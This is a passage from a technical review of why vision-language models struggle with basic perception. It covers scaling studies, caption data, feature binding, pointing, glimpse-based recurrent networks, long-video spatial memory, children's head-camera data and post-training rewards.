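The researchers also fitted a straight line to accuracy against model size for each ability. The line was significantly flatter for seven of the nine earlier-stage abilities than for the later-stage ones. It sloped downwards for taking another person's viewpoint.

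This result fits the architecture explanation, but another from the same study does not fit it well. Adding a short description of the concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6%, more than any other prompt the researchers tried. A prompt can't change a model's architecture, so the models must have had some ability they were not using.

Results from later studies are mixed. *KidVis* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's scores on visual primitives peaked at 8 billion parameters and fell at 30 billion, while two other model families barely improved with size. The paper concludes that basic perception seems to need new architectures. But the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is not clearly the larger model.

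*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared 19 models from four families and found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family on some type of question. The affected types included visual perception and spatial reasoning across several images, but also university-level science, where the architecture explanation predicts continued improvement with scale.

The most detailed test points the other way. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, measured 26 Qwen and InternVL models, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on high-resolution images shown at different sizes. They described the error rate L by

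L = e + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is the size of the language model, R is the number of visual tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and R grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving e, the error that scale does not remove.

| | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of e | 7.3% | 15.5% |
| Fits in which e was at most 1% | 72% | 53% |
| Fits in which e was at least 20% | 20% | 33% |
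| Questions with under 20% accuracy across all sizes | 26.5% | 42.2% |

Perception scores levelled off less often than reasoning scores, the opposite of what the architecture explanation predicts. But the perception tests often involve finding a small detail in a large photograph, and extra visual tokens help more with that than they would with imagining another person's view. Zhao and colleagues also varied how many tokens a model received when it answered, not how many pictures it was trained on.

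Accuracy was under 20% on about 31% of all questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so on many of these questions the models must have favored a particular wrong answer. Some answer keys may also be wrong.

Scores on both *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) and BabyVision have risen from one generation of commercial models to the next, which suggests that basic vision is still improving. But each generation changes the data, the design and the training together, so the scores don't show which of these caused the improvement.

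### More pictures or different pictures?

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP (an open version of the encoder CLIP) trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. Neither more training images nor larger model size brought performance close to human level on spatial relations, counting, negation or the order of events. The paper estimates that reaching that level through scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

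The paper attributes this levelling off to the captions, though it could also suggest an architectural limit. Captions, like other text, usually leave out obvious details, such as a cup being to the left of a plate. They mention numbers more often than spatial relations, and the encoders were relatively good at counting. An architectural limit would not explain why scores were higher for things that captions mention more often.

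If the captions cause the perception gaps, training on a modest number of pictures with the right text should help. *VisionFoundry* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 500 to 10,000 artificial images with questions about basic visual skills. Scores on perception tests rose steadily with the number of examples, with the largest gains on questions about three-dimensional space. Ten thousand examples are too few to show where the improvement would stop, but the model improved without a change in architecture.

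### Keeping features attached to the right object

Some researchers think that models have a more specific structural problem. Suppose a network describes a scene by adding up one vector for each feature it detects. It would then describe two different scenes in the same way:

red square and blue circle: v(red) + v(square) + v(blue) + v(circle)

blue square and red circle: v(blue) + v(square) + v(red) + v(circle)

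The two sums are equal, so the description doesn't indicate which shape is red. Working out which features belong to the same object is called the binding problem. A network could avoid it by using a separate vector for every combination, but 15 colours and 15 shapes would then require 225 vectors instead of 30, and the network would have no vector for a combination it had never encountered.

People largely solve the problem by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer quickly, they sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

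*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) found similar errors in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of the time. The models always detected a green circle among red circles, even with 50 other objects in the picture. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. Having many objects in the picture therefore caused errors only when those objects shared features with the target.

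The architecture may still be able to bind features. Real encoders keep many patch vectors, which carry information about position. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models develop internal position codes that bind an object's features together, and that binding errors occur when these codes fail.

One proposed remedy is to replace the patches with object slots, a small set of vectors each meant to hold one object. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) found that existing slot models were consistently worse at binding than ordinary patch vectors. The slot models were less able to separate the objects in a scene, and they lost fine details such as an object's exact properties.

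Training a model to point has worked better. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count in drawings of up to 10 objects. One version learned to give the number immediately, and another to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. On drawings with 11 to 15 objects, the version that answered immediately fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts, while the version that pointed still counted well.

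The researchers also looked inside Molmo, an open model trained to point. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention settled on one object. When they replaced that attention pattern with the pattern for a different object, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates.

Pointing is not yet a general solution. Both versions struggled to count things in real photographs, even when the counts were within their training range. A program generated the pointing examples, which would be hard to do for a wide range of tasks. Still, the same network made or avoided binding errors depending on how it had learned to answer, so fixing the errors in these drawings did not require a new architecture.

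### Looking more than once

Pointing also changes how a model computes its answer, because each coordinate it writes becomes part of the input for the next step. Some researchers want to build this kind of repeated, selective looking into the architecture.

Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, tested the idea with pictures of scattered switches. The model has to say whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. A person could go from switch to switch and keep track of a single number s, starting at 0:

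s ← (s + x) mod 2,

where x is 1 for a pressed switch and 0 for any other. The same rule works for 5 switches or 50. A network that processes the whole picture at once may instead learn a pattern that works only for the numbers of switches in its training data.

The researchers built a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. At each step it receives a sharp view of a small area and a blurred view of a larger area around it. It then updates its memory and chooses where to look next, or stops and answers. After training on pictures with 2 to 10 switches, it remained highly accurate on pictures with up to 20. The accuracy of a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained on the same task fell sharply beyond 10 switches.

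The network needed both the small views and the recurrence. A recurrent network given the whole picture at full sharpness did badly on larger numbers of switches. In a similar task where the order of the switches mattered, transformers (the usual architecture for language models) also failed on longer sequences, even when given the same small views as the recurrent network.

The ordinary Qwen model was significantly better than the new recurrent network at finding a letter of a particular colour among distracting letters, because Qwen could search the whole picture in parallel. The recurrent network had also learned from ideal examples of where to look, which researchers can generate for switches but not for most scenes.

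Ordinary models can get some of the benefit without recurrence. Madan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to find the points where a curve crosses the horizontal axis on a page of plots. Adding sharp views of chosen areas raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 82.3% on pages like those in training, and from 35.5% to 57.5% on pages with more plots and crossings than in training.

*The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports smaller gains from a method that chooses which parts of an image to inspect. The method raised the average score of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 73.3% to 77.7%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 70.9% to 74.9%. The smaller model with the method scored higher than the larger one without it.

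### Remembering places in long videos

A home robot has to remember where it saw the keys an hour ago and recognise a room when it comes back. In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether more spatial training data would be enough for this kind of memory. They trained a model on a large collection of spatial questions about images and videos, which raised its score on a test with short videos by more than 30 percentage points.

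The model still did badly on two new tests with long videos. In one, an unusual object such as a teddy bear appears in four places during a video of up to four hours, and the model must recall the places in order. In the other, it must count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs, across many rooms. Yang and colleagues concluded that scale alone is not enough.

The researchers proposed adding a component trained by latent prediction. The system uses this component's prediction error to decide what to store and when a new scene has begun. They report that the system clearly beat Gemini 2.5 on both tests.

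*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) showed that these results are weak evidence of spatial memory. The paper tested a simple program that keeps only the four frames that best match the name of the unusual object, then compares the surroundings in those frames with the possible answers. The program scored about 95% on four-hour videos and 96.7% on hour-long videos, where Cambrian-S scored 40.0%.

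They also played each ten-minute counting video several times in a row. Repeating a video doesn't change the number of different objects in it, but Cambrian-S's score fell from 42% to 0% after five repeats. The system counts the objects in each scene and adds up the results, so six chairs shown six times would become 36. The original test never showed the same room twice, which hid this problem.

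Despite these criticisms, models may still need a lasting memory. *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026) used more varied real-world videos and found that 13 leading types of model often scored close to chance.

Researchers have since built memory systems that help with some questions but not others. *SpatialMem* (2026) keeps a three-dimensional record of the rooms and objects in a video. It does well on room size and the order in which things appear, but its counts are worse than always guessing the most common number. It could find in its record only 56.3% of the things it was asked about, so the main limit was what got into memory. *LongSpace* (2026), which also uses an explicit memory, beat a version of Cambrian-S by 8.7 points on a test that LongSpace's developers designed.

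*Spatial-TTT* (2026) adjusts some of the model's weights while the model watches video. It beat every other system tested on the original counting task. But no room appears twice in that task, so the result doesn't show whether the model would recognise one it had seen before.

Some gains in spatial understanding don't require long-term memory. *Cambrian-P* (2026) adds information about the camera's position and direction. It trained only on the Cambrian-S data but scored 5.0 to 6.2 points higher than Cambrian-S and two other specialised models on the test with short videos. A model can therefore learn more about space from the same videos if it also learns how the camera moved.

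### What can a model learn from a child's recordings?

Children learn to see and speak from far less data than AI models receive, which suggests that the models learn inefficiently. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model like CLIP on 61 hours of recordings from one child's head-mounted camera. The model learned to match some words to the right objects, which showed that such recordings contain usable information about what words mean.

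Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EgoBabyVLM* with 863 hours of video from 31 children and a harder test of words and grammar. They trained a contrastive model, which learns to match images and text, and a generative model, which learns to write captions. To see how much the data mattered, they trained the same designs on similar amounts of other material. They also measured how well the words matched the pictures, on a scale where 0 means no better than random pairing.

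| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with written captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| The same, with 75% of captions shuffled | – | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Captioned images, all captions shuffled | – | 48.8% | 49.4% |

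Guessing would give 50%, so the models learned almost nothing about language from the children's recordings. The same designs learned much more from captioned images, which shows that the data was a large part of the problem. Parents seldom describe exactly what is in front of a child, and may talk about lunch while the child looks at a shoe.

But children do learn from this kind of experience, so the data can't be the whole explanation either. The contrastive model was fairly tolerant of wrong captions, since it still scored 61.2% when three quarters of them were shuffled. Everyday speech may match the scene even less often than those shuffled captions did, or it may be harder to learn from for other reasons. The average utterance in the children's recordings was five words long, half the length of a caption.

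The comparison is still unfair because the model and the child learn from different experience. The recordings last only about 5% as long as the waking hours of LeCun's four-year-old. A head camera doesn't record exactly where a child is looking or what an object feels like in the hand. The model also cannot choose what to explore, because it learns only from recordings.

Children may also inherit some of their visual ability, but engineers could make up for that without a new architecture by first training a network on other data. Lin and colleagues' challenge doesn't allow this, because models may train only on the children's recordings. Researchers could test how much such pretraining matters by starting with an encoder already trained on other videos. If the model then learned words easily from the children's recordings, its main problem would have been learning to see from so little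 data. If it still failed, the difficulty would more likely be working out what the words refer to.

Lin and colleagues suggest improvements such as linking speech to events a little earlier or later, using gaze and pointing as clues, and connecting words with the effects of actions. Some of these would require new network designs, but others mainly require different data or a different training objective.

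### What training rewards

Even with enough data and a suitable architecture, a model could still see badly because its training rewards other things. Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) found that this improves perception too little, because the reward depends more closely on reasoning.

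A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model reads a picture correctly with probability p and reasons correctly with probability r. If either step fails, it guesses among four options. Its chance of being right is then

P = 0.25 + 0.75pr.

If a model perceives correctly 90% of the time and reasons correctly 40% of the time, raising its reasoning accuracy by 10 percentage points increases its final-answer accuracy by 6.75 points, while the same gain in perception increases it by only 3. Training on the final answer would therefore favour better reasoning. This bias may shrink as models improve, because training would favour better perception once the model reasoned more reliably than it perceived.

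The paper's remedy, a separate reward for describing the picture correctly, improved the model's final answers. The order of training also matters. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on perception and reasoning in separate stages, and the model averaged 42.3% on visual mathematics. The average fell to 37.7% when the researchers disrupted the order of the stages. In the same study, rewarding a model for answers that a computer can check taught perception better than having it imitate captions.

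*Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos* (2026) trained a model on artificial videos that teach skills such as judging direction and speed. Training on 37,000 examples in three rounds of increasing difficulty worked better than training on 50,000 examples in a single round.

Most of these gains are only a few points, and they come from small models. The pointing experiment is stronger evidence that training methods matter, because the two versions of the model differed mainly in what they had to write.

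Pointing does not always work. Madan and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-VL to write down where each switch was, but it still failed on longer sequences. One possible reason is that pointing makes counting unusually easy. The model in the counting experiment numbered the objects as it went, so the last number it wrote was the answer. With the switches, the answer can change at every step, and the recurrent network kept track of it better.
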